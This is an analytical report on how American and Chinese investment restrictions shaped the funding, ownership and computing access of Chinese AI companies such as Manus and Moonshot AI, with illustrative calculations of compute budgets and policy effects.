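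DeepSeek could not spend all of the $23 billion on Huawei chips this year, even if Huawei served no other customer, because Huawei expects to earn only $12 billion from AI chips in all of 2026. Huawei's output also limits how quickly DeepSeek can equip the planned gigawatt. If each chip draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling, a gigawatt can power 500,000 chips, a third of Huawei's expected output for the year. DeepSeek can spread its purchases over several years or outbid other Chinese laboratories. It can also spend the money on salaries, computing time abroad and whatever Nvidia chips Washington and Beijing allow it to buy.

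## Manus: American backing, relocation and Beijing's own ban

Unlike DeepSeek, Manus had an American investor. The start-up makes an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, such as searching the internet and writing a report. In April 2025 Manus raised $75 million from Benchmark, a Californian venture firm known for its early stakes in eBay and Uber. It then moved from China to Singapore and sold itself to Meta, the owner of Facebook, for about $2 billion. If American know-how and prestige matter to any Chinese AI company, they should matter to Manus. But Beijing forced Meta to give the company up, and Chinese investors bought it back.

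### From Wuhan to Singapore

Butterfly Effect, the company behind Manus, started in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. Its first product was a browser extension that let people use several AI models in one place. The company raised $10 million in 2024 and turned to building an agent, according to Deutscher (2026) in *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*. Its early investors included Tencent and two Chinese venture firms, ZhenFund and HongShan (formerly Sequoia China).

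The Manus agent launched in March 2025, by invitation only. Videos of it at work spread quickly, and Chinese state media and analysts hailed it as a possible next DeepSeek, according to China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Become Manus’ Largest Shareholder Amid Beijing’s Order* (2026). Benchmark invested the following month.

By early May the US Treasury was examining the investment. The outbound investment rule had been in force for four months, but the rule's computing thresholds were a poor fit for Manus because the company built its software around models that other companies had trained. Then Manus left China, and Rhodium Group reports that Treasury struggled to justify its review of a company based in Singapore.

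Manus moved in June 2025. It dismissed much of its Chinese staff and stopped serving users in China, according to 杨 (2026), in *消息称腾讯将从 Meta 手中接下股份，成为 Manus 最大股东*. The timing suggests that Benchmark's money or Treasury's inquiry contributed to the move. But Manus also had good reasons of its own to leave, since it ran on American models and sold mostly abroad.

### The sale and its reversal

Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025. Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, said the sale would give the company a stronger foundation without changing how its product worked or how it made decisions, according to China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Acquire Manus After Meta’s Deal Falls Through* (2026). The early investors sold their shares.

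In April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investment for China's planning agency, the NDRC, prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. China rarely does this to a deal that has already closed. State television said the decision targeted companies that shed their Chinese origins before going abroad. Critics call it "Singapore-washing" when a Chinese company changes its address but keeps operating partly from China. Manus had moved without asking Chinese regulators, and Wendy Chang of the Mercator Institute for China Studies took the order as a sign that Beijing would no longer tolerate companies getting around its rules this way.

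The separation took nearly four months. By June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to phase out Manus, while the founders were looking for $1 billion to buy it back, according to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026). Manus also considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026).

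Manus stayed in Singapore in the end. *Tencent in talks to become Manus’ largest shareholder* (Dina, 2026) describes a plan in which earlier investors would buy the company back from Meta for about what Meta had paid, and Tencent would hold the largest stake, though less than half. The founders joined the buyback and Benchmark chose not to, according to DoNews' *消息称腾讯牵头回购Manus*. On 11 August Manus announced that it was independent again. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that it also told some users it would delete their data from the months under Meta. In October it raised more than $500 million from the private equity firm Boyu Capital, Tencent and others, reportedly at a valuation of $4 billion.

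| Period | Base | Main outside owners |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to April 2025 | Beijing and Wuhan | ZhenFund, HongShan, Tencent |
| April to December 2025 | Singapore from June | The same, and Benchmark |
| December 2025 to August 2026 | Singapore | Meta |
| Since August 2026 | Singapore | Tencent, HongShan, ZhenFund, and Boyu from October |

It is unclear how many engineers moved to Singapore, or whether any have gone back to China.

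The buyback was a bargain. If the $4 billion includes the $500 million of new money, the existing shares were worth $3.5 billion in October, 75 percent more than the buyers had agreed to pay Meta in the summer. Manus's revenue had grown about fourfold since December, and 凤凰网's *外媒：收购Meta持股，腾讯将成Manus最大股东* (2026) says this made the price look fairly cheap. An unnamed source whom 杨 cites said that regulators had directed the change of ownership and that private capital had funded Meta's exit. Tencent may therefore have bought partly to oblige the government, though the low price alone probably made the deal attractive.

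### What Manus gained from Americans

Press reports give the size of Benchmark's investment but almost no detail about what its partners did for Manus. One has to infer their contribution from what the company already had in April 2025 and what it gained afterwards.

Chinese investors could easily have supplied the money. Tencent was already a shareholder, DeepSeek's success had just made Chinese AI fashionable, and several Chinese laboratories had each raised far more than $75 million in a single round the year before. The October 2026 round was more than six times as large as Benchmark's investment.

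It is harder to judge whether Benchmark's backing helped Manus get access to American models. 钛媒体's *Manus重新独立，Agent之战换了打法* cites a 2025 report that Manus paid Anthropic about $2 for the average task. Anthropic does not offer its models in China, so an investor who could arrange access would be valuable to a Chinese start-up. But Manus had launched its agent before Benchmark invested, presumably already using American models. Moving to Singapore probably did more than Benchmark to secure that access.

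Chinese ownership could now put Manus's access to Anthropic's models at risk. In September 2025 Anthropic announced that it would stop serving companies more than half owned by Chinese companies, wherever they were based. Whether this applies to Manus depends on how much of it the founders still own and on how Anthropic classifies funds like HongShan's. If it does apply, Manus would have to switch to other models, and $75 million from Tencent would have been a poor substitute for the same sum from Benchmark because it would have added to Manus's Chinese ownership.

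Manus also found customers abroad, passing $100 million in annualised revenue within eight months of launch even though it had stopped serving China. Benchmark may have introduced some business customers, but videos had made the product famous before Benchmark invested.

Meta's help is much easier to see. Within two months of buying Manus, Meta began adding it to the software that more than 10 million advertisers use to manage their ads, and later to its business messaging service. By the end of June, Manus's annualised revenue was about $400 million. If Manus had kept adding $12.5 million a month, its average over its first eight months, it would have reached about $175 million. The $225 million difference is a crude estimate of the annualised revenue Manus gained from Meta's customers. It is probably too high, because demand for AI agents was rising everywhere and growth often speeds up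 at successful start-ups.

Tencent has comparable reach in China through its messaging app WeChat, but Manus could hardly have used it without switching to Chinese models, so no Chinese backer could have matched the Americans' reach. That advantage, though, depended on Meta owning the whole company. A venture firm with a small stake can introduce a founder to Meta's managers, but it cannot put a product in front of 10 million advertisers.

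Benchmark may have helped Manus find its buyer, and having an American shareholder may have made the purchase easier for Meta to defend in Washington. Meta paid about 20 times annualised revenue. The October investors valued Manus at only 8 to 10 times, partly because they did not know how much of the revenue would remain after the separation, but in dollars their valuation was twice what Meta had paid. Nobody knows what Tencent would have offered in December 2025 if Meta had not been bidding.

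Benchmark's backing must have added little to Manus's credibility among people who already followed Chinese AI, because state media had praised Manus before the firm invested. It probably meant more to American companies that were wary of buying software from a start-up with offices in Wuhan. Backing from HongShan, despite its excellent reputation in Beijing, would not have reassured them in the same way.

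American connections were clearly valuable to Manus, but most of the visible value came from American models, foreign customers and Meta. The outbound investment rule does not restrict a Chinese company's access to American models or foreign customers. It could stop Benchmark from investing, but outsiders can only guess how much Benchmark contributed. A laboratory that trains its own models and sells mainly in China would have much less to gain from these connections than Manus had.

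The break with Meta delayed Manus. Six months passed between Beijing's order and the new funding round. In September Meta released its own agent, Muse, which people downloaded more than 3.4 million times in under three weeks. Manus still kept working on its product, and at the end of that month it released a new version that, by the company's own figures, cut running costs by 32 percent in one test.

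### What China loses when a company moves

The formula for lost money, L(1 − s), assumes that a company stays where it is. Suppose a Chinese start-up with 100 engineers stands to lose $75 million of American money. If it stays and Tencent replaces all of the money, the loss is zero. If it moves to Singapore to keep its American investor, taking 40 engineers and dismissing 60, it has as much money as before, but China has lost the company. Other Chinese companies can hire the 60, though the founders will probably have taken the people they valued most.

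An investment restriction can therefore hurt China even if Chinese money is plentiful, because it gives founders who want American backing a reason to leave. Supporters of the outbound rule could count Manus as a success. The company has been headquartered outside China since June 2025, and an American company owned it for more than seven months of that time.

Manus's agent kept improving after the team moved to Singapore, with American models and then with Meta's customers. Chinese competitors could still study it and build something similar. Relocation therefore helps if Washington wants China to have fewer good AI companies, but it does much less to keep the technology out of China.

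Beijing restored Chinese ownership of Manus, but Meta's staff kept what they had learned while working with the company. Meta stepped up its own work on agents after the deal fell through. It is not known whether Manus influenced Muse.

### How the October proposal would reach Singapore

Treasury's October 2026 proposal would make such a move much less useful to founders who want American money. According to Rhodium Group, the rule would cover a company anywhere in the world if a Chinese government body, company, citizen or permanent resident can direct its management through voting shares, a contract or other means. Treasury would also look at where a company does most of its business, regardless of its stated headquarters.

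Under these rules, Benchmark could not have invested in April 2025, because the proposed ban covers agent software regardless of who trained the model inside it. Moving to Singapore would not have helped if Xiao Hong is a Chinese citizen, which is very probable for the founder of a Wuhan and Beijing start-up. Benchmark also could not have invested through a foreign subsidiary, because the programme restricts foreign entities that Americans control, as WilmerHale notes. A determined founder could give up Chinese citizenship or hand control to someone else. AMEC's founder, Gerald Yin, changed his nationality to stay in business, though he took Chinese citizenship rather than giving it up.

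The proposal would give founders one less reason to leave China, which is awkward for its supporters. If founders cannot get American venture money even after they leave, some will stay and raise yuan instead. American customers and models would still draw others abroad. The test could also catch a Chinese citizen who has lived in Singapore for 15 years and started a company there with no connection to Chinese AI.

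### Beijing's instructions to refuse American money

Three months after Meta's purchase, Beijing was itself restricting American investment. Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026) reported on 24 April that the NDRC and other agencies had told several private technology companies to reject American money in funding rounds unless the government explicitly approved it. The companies included Moonshot AI and StepFun, which develop language models. The Standard reported that officials had also told ByteDance not to let American investors buy existing shares without clearance.

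The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms* notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the report and that no Chinese official confirmed it. The account therefore rests on Bloomberg's unnamed sources, but it is plausible because the NDRC was undoing the Manus sale in the same month.

China has also tightened its controls on what leaves the country. Under regulations that took effect in mid-2026, the authorities can review overseas investments and transfers for risks to national security, according to China Money Network. The rules cover people as well as money and goods, so a company may need approval to send technical experts abroad, run training courses there or staff a cross-border project. Christopher Beddor of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics thinks they mainly target Chinese companies and investors who might move sensitive technology beyond Beijing's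 oversight. *China's New Outbound Investment Rule Reshapes Deal Risk*, a Law360 article by lawyers at Freshfields, notes that the penalties include personal liability.

A founder who wanted to repeat what Manus did in June 2025 would probably now need permission, and might be personally punished for acting without it. The controls also reach well beyond the United States, and Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, expects that they could make it harder for Europeans to get Chinese AI expertise. Companies have had little time to react, and James Zimmerman, who chairs the American Chamber of Commerce in China, thinks it is too early to speak of a major change in how businesses deal with their Chinese partners.

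### Why Beijing would turn the money away

Critics of the American rule could take the April instructions as strong evidence for their side. If the Chinese government tells its leading AI start-ups to refuse American money, it presumably thinks they can do without it. The timing fits, because Chinese venture funding was recovering strongly in 2026 and two Chinese language-model companies, Zhipu and MiniMax, had listed in Hong Kong in January. The same instruction would have hurt start-ups much more in 2023, when venture money for Chinese AI was scarce.

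But a government may also give up something useful to gain control. The instructions followed the sale of Manus, which embarrassed Beijing because China lost a celebrated company. They had little to do with a surplus of capital. The ByteDance restriction also suggests a desire for control. Blocking sales of existing shares does not affect how much ByteDance can spend on AI, because the company receives no money from those sales. It does limit how much of the company Americans own and what they can learn as shareholders.

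The Next Web's article notes that American money brings managerial expertise and access to talent networks, and argues that Beijing wants to oversee these as well. That would explain why Beijing asked for approval instead of banning the money. If officials thought American investors had nothing to offer, they would have little reason to allow for approval. But they may have done so only to have something to trade in talks with Washington.

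The desire for control explains the details better, and plentiful Chinese money let officials assert control without giving up much. So the instructions are only modest evidence that American investment is dispensable. They show what Chinese officials believe or what losses they will accept, and officials can be wrong about what a start-up needs. Officials also don't bear most of the losses, since a founder who has to refuse a good offer from California may have to accept a lower price or a redemption clause in Beijing.

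### Measuring one ban behind another

When both governments block the same investments, it is hard to tell how much effect the American rule has. Suppose American funds want to make ten investments in Chinese AI companies. Washington's rule would stop six and Beijing's would stop seven. Five deals would be stopped by both, so the two rules together would stop eight.

| Rules in force | Investments stopped |
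|---|---|
| Washington's only | 6 |
| Beijing's only | 7 |
| Both | 8 |

With Beijing's restriction already in place, Washington's stops only one more deal. An economist who attributed the entire fall in American investment, from ten deals to two, to the Treasury rule would exaggerate its effect. But it would also be misleading to say the rule does almost nothing, because it would stop six deals if Beijing lifted its restriction.

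Difference-in-differences does not solve the problem, because it requires both groups of companies to face the same Chinese policy. Since the spring of 2026, Beijing seems to have put special restrictions on many of the companies the American rule covers. If American investment falls further in Chinese AI laboratories than in Chinese consumer companies, either government's restrictions could be the cause.

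That leaves about 15 months, from January 2025 to the spring of 2026, in which the American rule applied without Beijing's instructions. This period is short, and the enthusiasm that followed DeepSeek's R1 makes it harder to interpret. Treasury's count of about 100 notifications covers roughly 21 months, including around half a year after the instructions. A monthly breakdown could show whether notifications dropped in April 2026. It would still miss unreported deals, although Treasury says it has been monitoring investments that may have broken the rule or gone unreported.

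The two policies are also connected. If the American rule helped push Manus to Singapore, and the later sale to Meta led Beijing to restrict American money, then Beijing's ban is partly an indirect result of the American rule. Counting that part as an effect of the rule would make American policy look more powerful, while leaving it out would attribute to Beijing alone a decision that might not have happened without American pressure. One company's history isn't enough to settle how to count it, especially when it is unclear why Manus moved.

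## Moonshot AI: whether less money now holds Chinese laboratories back

In April 2026, Chinese officials reportedly told a group of companies to refuse American money, including Moonshot AI, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi models. By the end of July, Moonshot had raised another $5.5 billion, apparently without American investors. That month it stopped accepting new subscribers because it lacked the computing power to serve them. Unlike DeepSeek, Moonshot never had a hedge fund behind it, so it is a better guide to what a new Chinese laboratory would face.

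### Who paid for Kimi

Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in 2023, after studying at Carnegie Mellon University and working at Google Brain and Meta AI. He therefore brought some American know-how to the company, and no investment rule could have stopped that. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) lists Alibaba, Tencent, IDG Capital and HSG, formerly Sequoia China, among Moonshot's shareholders.

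Alibaba made the largest early investment. It led a round in February 2024 that valued Moonshot at $2.5 billion, and it reported paying about $800 million for roughly 36 percent of the company. The valuation then hardly changed for a year. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot AI’s $20bn valuation seals one of China’s fastest AI funding trajectories* (2026), the $20 billion valuation in May 2026 was about seven times the valuation sixteen months earlier, which implies $2.9 billion in January 2025. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports that Kimi's monthly users fell from more than 20 million to about 9 million by the end of 2025 as DeepSeek gained users.

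Moonshot's fortunes changed within months.

| Round | Raised | Value of the company | Investors named in reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | About $1 billion | $2.5 billion | Alibaba |
| Late 2025 | $500 million | About $4.5 billion | |
| February 2026 | Over $700 million | Over $10 billion | Alibaba, Tencent |
| May 2026 | $2 billion | Over $20 billion | Meituan, China Mobile, CPE, Tsing Ventures |
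| July 2026 | $3.5 billion | $35 billion | |
| October 2026 | Not reported | About $50 billion | |

The amounts for late 2025 and February 2026 come from CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). Deep News' *Chinese AI Unicorn Secures $7 Billion Funding at Over $10 Billion Valuation* names Alibaba and Tencent as investors in the February round, though its headline overstates the round's size tenfold. Song's *Moonshot AI raises $2 billion at valuation above $20 billion* lists the May investors, and Lv's *Moonshot AI’s Latest Fundraiser Lifts Valuation to USD35 Billion* (2026) confirms the July figures. The October valuation appears in Sacra's research and in Kitson's *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion* (2026).

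Some reports seem to disagree because they give Moonshot's valuation before the new money came in. Bloomberg reported in March that Moonshot was seeking $1 billion at a valuation of $18 billion. This was probably the round that closed at $2 billion, since $18 billion plus $2 billion makes the $20 billion reported in May. Similarly, Kitson's valuation of $31.5 billion for the summer round becomes $35 billion when the $3.5 billion in new money is added.

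The higher share price let Moonshot raise money while giving up much less of the company. It gave up about 10 percent of its shares for $2 billion in May and another 10 percent for $3.5 billion in July. At its January 2025 valuation, it would have had to give up about 41 percent to raise $2 billion.

Nobody outside the company can say how much of this came from dollar funds, and reports do not specify whether HSG and IDG Capital used their dollar or yuan funds. Moonshot had an overseas holding company, the structure that Chinese start-ups commonly use to take foreign investment, so foreign money very probably played a part in the early rounds. It had to unwind that structure after Chinese regulators changed their rules, according to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. The known investors of 2026 are all Chinese, and a public prospectus should eventually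 show who owns the rest.

### An investor with chips

Alibaba has also supplied Moonshot with computing power. Moonshot trained Kimi K3, released in July 2026, on 20,000 Nvidia chips in Alibaba's cloud, according to a Bloomberg story cited by The Next Web. Bloomberg's sources said the chips were H200s, which are one generation older than Nvidia's current Blackwell chips. Alibaba disputed the type of chip but not the deal.

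Usable compute is min(B/p, Q). Most investors can increase only the budget, B, but Alibaba could also increase Q, the number of chips Moonshot could get at all. An American venture firm would have struggled to find 20,000 Nvidia chips inside China at any price, so Alibaba was more than a substitute for foreign money. Depending on Alibaba is risky, though, because Kimi K3 now outperforms Alibaba's own Qwen models and the company may want those chips for its own researchers.

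### American and Chinese budgets

Private investment in American AI companies reached $285.9 billion in 2025. Tng's total for Chinese companies that year was $10.5 billion, about a twenty-seventh as much. In May 2026 Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, raised $65 billion in one round, more than Moonshot was worth in October. Excluding Moonshot's October round, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot together raised about $39 billion in 2026, three fifths of what Anthropic raised in May.

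Other estimates of the gap are smaller. *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models* (Yap, 2026), a commentary in Fortune, says Chinese start-ups have a tenth of the money available to American ones. A summary of the commentary by China Money Network (2026) says American AI companies received over $380 billion in venture funding between 2023 and 2026. That must be a narrower count than the $285.9 billion. Otherwise, less than $100 billion would remain for all the other years together, and Anthropic's round alone would account for most of it.

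Start-up totals also leave out China's largest spenders. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Tencent reported capital spending of 76.8 billion yuan ($10.7 billion) for 2024, and the Financial Times reported that ByteDance was planning 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) for 2026. With Alibaba's pledge spread evenly over three years, these come to about $50 billion a year, nearly five times what Tng counted for all Chinese AI start-ups in 2025. The sum is rough, because it mixes different years and includes servers for online shopping, games and advertising.

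Even with these companies included, the gap remains, because the American technology giants spend several times as much on their own data centres. But including them matters for a laboratory like Moonshot, which trained its best model, Kimi K3, on chips that Alibaba had paid for. Moonshot's funding rounds alone understate the capital behind that model.

### How far behind the models are

Despite this difference in money, the gap in performance is small. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

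A test of Kimi K3 suggests why estimates for cybersecurity are less flattering. The British and American government institutes that evaluate AI models published it in July 2026, and Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe the results:

| Task | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Took full control of a program, out of 41 recent flaws in browser software | 0 | 20 on average |
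| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The institutes had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary users would have seen a smaller difference. Even so, a model can be close to the leaders on general tests and well behind them on long, difficult tasks. American companies also keep some of their strongest models from the public, so a comparison of public models leaves those out.

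Factors other than money also narrow the gap, so critics of capital restrictions cannot take the three months as proof that money matters little. DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026) attributes K3's success to months of work on the model's design and training methods, which Yang had presented at an Nvidia conference in March. Such work spreads easily. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, find that Chinese research shifted towards methods that save computing power after the American chip controls of 2022. They also find that developers copied and adapted Chinese language-model software more often around the times Washington tightened its policy. The timing does not prove that the controls caused either change, but chip shortages give researchers an obvious reason to use less computing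 power.

A laboratory can also train its model on answers collected from a rival's models, a practice called distillation. The White House has accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's models. Moonshot had not answered requests for comment when *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) appeared. (The headline's figure is in Singapore dollars.) If the accusation is true, some of the American companies' spending also reduced Moonshot's costs.

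A simple calculation gives an idea of how much these other causes matter. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of performance to a third each year, and nothing else helps a follower. A laboratory that is t years behind then needs a share of the leader's compute equal to

3^(−t).

A laboratory three months behind the leader needs 76 percent of the leader's compute, and one with only 10 percent would be about two years behind. If Moonshot trains with roughly a tenth of the leaders' compute, most of its advantage over that prediction must come from better methods of its own, published research, distillation or tests that overstate its models' abilities. Its share of compute may well be higher than its share of money, though, since American companies also spend on salaries, failed experiments and serving far more users.

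The small gap also doesn't show how good Kimi would be with more money. Keeping the gap small may be expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading-edge models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, so a laboratory that needs $2 billion this year could need $4 billion to $7 billion next year just to hold its position.

### What Moonshot could buy

Moonshot does not publish its budget or its chip contracts, but there are enough reported figures for a rough version of min(B/p, Q). It needs these assumptions:

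1. Moonshot raised about $6.2 billion in the first seven months of 2026 and spends it over two years. It also has annual revenue of about $1 billion, Sacra's estimate for August. If half of the total goes to computing, the budget is about $2 billion a year.
2. It keeps the 20,000 chips in Alibaba's cloud, all of them H200s, and pays $2 an hour for each, the price DeepSeek assumed for its own older chips. That costs $350 million a year.
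3. Renting a Blackwell chip abroad costs about $27,000 a year. This comes from a data centre in Osaka, where the Japanese company Datasection has a three-year, $406 million contract for 5,000 B200 chips, according to a news item republished by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange.
4. Renting a restricted Blackwell chip inside China costs about $84,000 a year.
5. An H200 counts as one H100, and a Blackwell chip counts as 2.3.

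The price inside China is the least certain. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes financing papers, obtained by Bloomberg, in which Moonshot agrees to pay 432 million yuan ($64.8 million) to rent 32 servers in the western city of Qingyang. Bloomberg estimated that this was about 350 percent above the American rate. The servers' owner describes itself as a drone distributor and bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business with the owner. The length of the contract is unknown. With eight chips in each server, the rent comes to about $84,000 per chip a year if the contract lasts three years, or $127,000 if it lasts two.

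After paying Alibaba, Moonshot has $1.65 billion for other chips. Its total compute, measured in H100s, is

20,000 + 2.3 × min($1.65 billion / p, Q),

where p is now the yearly rent of a Blackwell chip and Q the number of them that Moonshot can find. The table also shows what happens if the whole computing budget is only $1 billion.

| Chips available besides Alibaba's | Compute with $2 billion | Compute with $1 billion | Binding constraint |
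|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 20,000 | Chips |
| One foreign cluster of 8,000 | 38,000 | 38,000 | Chips |
| As many as it can pay for abroad | 160,000 | 75,000 | Money |
| As many as it can pay for inside China, none abroad | 65,000 | 38,000 | Money |

If Moonshot can find only one cluster abroad, halving its budget would not reduce its compute, because it would spend less than $600 million a year on both clusters and could not spend the rest on chips. If foreign data centres will rent it as much as it wants, the same cut would reduce its compute by more than half.

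Whether money or chip supply limits Moonshot depends on how many foreign chips it can find. With $2 billion a year, it could rent about 61,000 Blackwell chips, so money would be the limit only if it could find more than that. In November 2026 Moonshot was in talks with at least one European data centre about clusters of 8,000 chips or more, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. It wanted them mainly to serve users, but it also asked about training. Tencent had already secured most of Datasection's first 15,000 Blackwell chips through contracts worth over $1.2 billion, according to Wccftech, citing the Financial Times. Moonshot therefore seems to be well short of the number of chips it has the money to rent.

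This could change fairly quickly. Nvidia makes millions of AI chips a year, so 61,000 is a tiny part of its output. Moonshot's difficulty is finding data-centre owners who have free capacity and are willing to rent to it. American law does not currently stop cloud companies from renting chips to Chinese customers (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). If that remains true and more capacity opens, Moonshot's budget will matter more each year. If Washington forbids such rentals, Moonshot will fall back to the situation in the first or last row of the table, depending on how many restricted chips reach China.

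Moonshot could also buy chips from Huawei. Five percent of the chips Huawei expects to make in 2026 would be 75,000 chips, with the computing power of about 44,000 H100s. At Huawei's expected revenue per chip, these would cost around $600 million, which Moonshot could easily afford. But Huawei has other customers for every chip it makes. Its chips are also easier to use for running a finished model than for training a new one, as DeepSeek found when it tried to train on them.

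### Whether money or chips run out first

Yap's commentary, as summarised by China Money Network, describes three problems that Moonshot's success hides: policy-driven funds favour later-stage companies, competition for specialists drives up salaries, and Chinese companies struggle to make a profit at home. Yap therefore expects start-ups to rely more on share offerings, private loans and revenue-sharing agreements. This fits the dumbbell-shaped market that Caixin Global described.

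The evidence suggests that a lack of money is not holding back the famous laboratories. Moonshot set out to raise $1 billion to $2 billion in July but raised $3.5 billion, and it was approaching investors about the next round before the month ended. *China's AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days* (Dina, 2026) describes a general rush of investment into Chinese AI and counts 381 Chinese start-ups worth at least $1 billion.

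Moonshot's suspension of new subscriptions is stronger evidence of what held it back. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports that the company had stopped taking new subscribers by 20 July, a few days after K3's release, because demand exceeded its computing power. A company short of cash does not usually turn away paying customers, unless each subscription costs more to serve than it brings in. Moonshot could have covered such losses with the billions of dollars it had coming, but it could not get enough chips in time.

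Moonshot's reported efforts to get restricted chips also suggest that it is short of chips more than money. American officials say it bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds for training, according to *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026). *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company is looking for more of them to train a much larger successor to Kimi K3. If Moonshot really paid four and a half times the American price in Qingyang, it had money to spare and no cheaper source for those chips. Yet money also matters most for these purchases, because at that price $100 million rents fewer than 1,200 chips for a year, compared with about 3,700 in Osaka.

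The shortage of chips also explains part of the funding gap. American laboratories raise tens of billions of dollars because they can spend the money on chips. If a Chinese laboratory could not use $65 billion, neither it nor its investors would have a reason to seek a deal of that size. Yap's figure of one tenth therefore probably overstates how much money Chinese laboratories want but cannot get.

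Chips held Moonshot back more than money did in 2026, but money may have been the bigger constraint in 2025. Moonshot was losing users, its valuation was low, and when it raised over $700 million in February 2026, it planned to spend the money mainly on computing power, training K3 and rewarding its staff, according to CnTechPost's *Moonshot nears completion of new funding round, valuation surpasses $10 billion* (2026). It evidently expected to find computing power for sale. With another $500 million a year earlier, it might have finished K3 sooner, if Alibaba or someone else had the chips.

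### What American investors would have added

In the second half of 2025, the outbound investment rule might still have allowed Americans to invest in Moonshot. Kimi K2, the main model Moonshot released that year, uses 32 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to its technical report. By the approximation used for DeepSeek's V3, training took about 3 × 10^24 operations, so the ban would probably not have applied, just as with V3, unless the investor knew that Moonshot was already developing a larger model. The ban is more likely to cover K3, since Moonshot's 20,000 chips would pass the limit in about 15 days if each sustained 400 trillion operations a second.

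Beijing's instructions were also an obstacle to American investment in Moonshot's later rounds, so any estimate of what that money could have done must assume that both governments would have allowed it.

CSET's figures suggest that Americans supplied perhaps 9 to 18 percent of the money that Chinese AI companies raised between 2015 and 2021. If Americans had supplied 15 percent of Moonshot's funding in the first seven months of 2026, and no Chinese investor had put in less as a result, Moonshot would have raised $7.3 billion instead of $6.2 billion. On the assumptions above, its yearly computing budget would have been about $275 million larger. That would have rented about 10,000 more Blackwell chips abroad and increased its compute by about 15 percent, if foreign data centres had them available. If Moonshot could find only one cluster of 8,000 chips to rent, the extra money would have bought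 no additional compute.

Even this is probably too generous, because Moonshot had more willing investors in July than it had planned for. As with DeepSeek, American money would partly have replaced Chinese money or pushed up the share price.

Whether less money now holds back Chinese AI start-ups as a whole depends on how much Americans would otherwise have invested in them. If Americans had supplied 18 percent of the total, they would have added $2.3 billion to the $10.5 billion that these companies raised in 2025, closing less than 1 percent of the gap with the United States. But the boom has made American investors far more willing to spend on AI than they were in 2021. If they had invested just 5 percent as much in Chinese AI companies as went into American ones, they would have added $14 billion, more than doubling the Chinese total. Nobody can observe which estimate is closer to the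 truth, and the difference matters most for 2025, when Chinese money had not yet returned.

Americans may still fund part of Kimi's development in other ways. In September 2026 Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google over sharing revenue if they host its model, according to China Money Network. Such a deal would bring Moonshot dollars without requiring it to sell shares. Customers could also use Kimi on the American companies' chips, which would free some of Moonshot's own for training. Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong in early 2027 and hopes to raise as much as $5 billion, though Chinese data-security investigations could delay the listing. As with Zhipu, Americans could buy its shares once they trade there.
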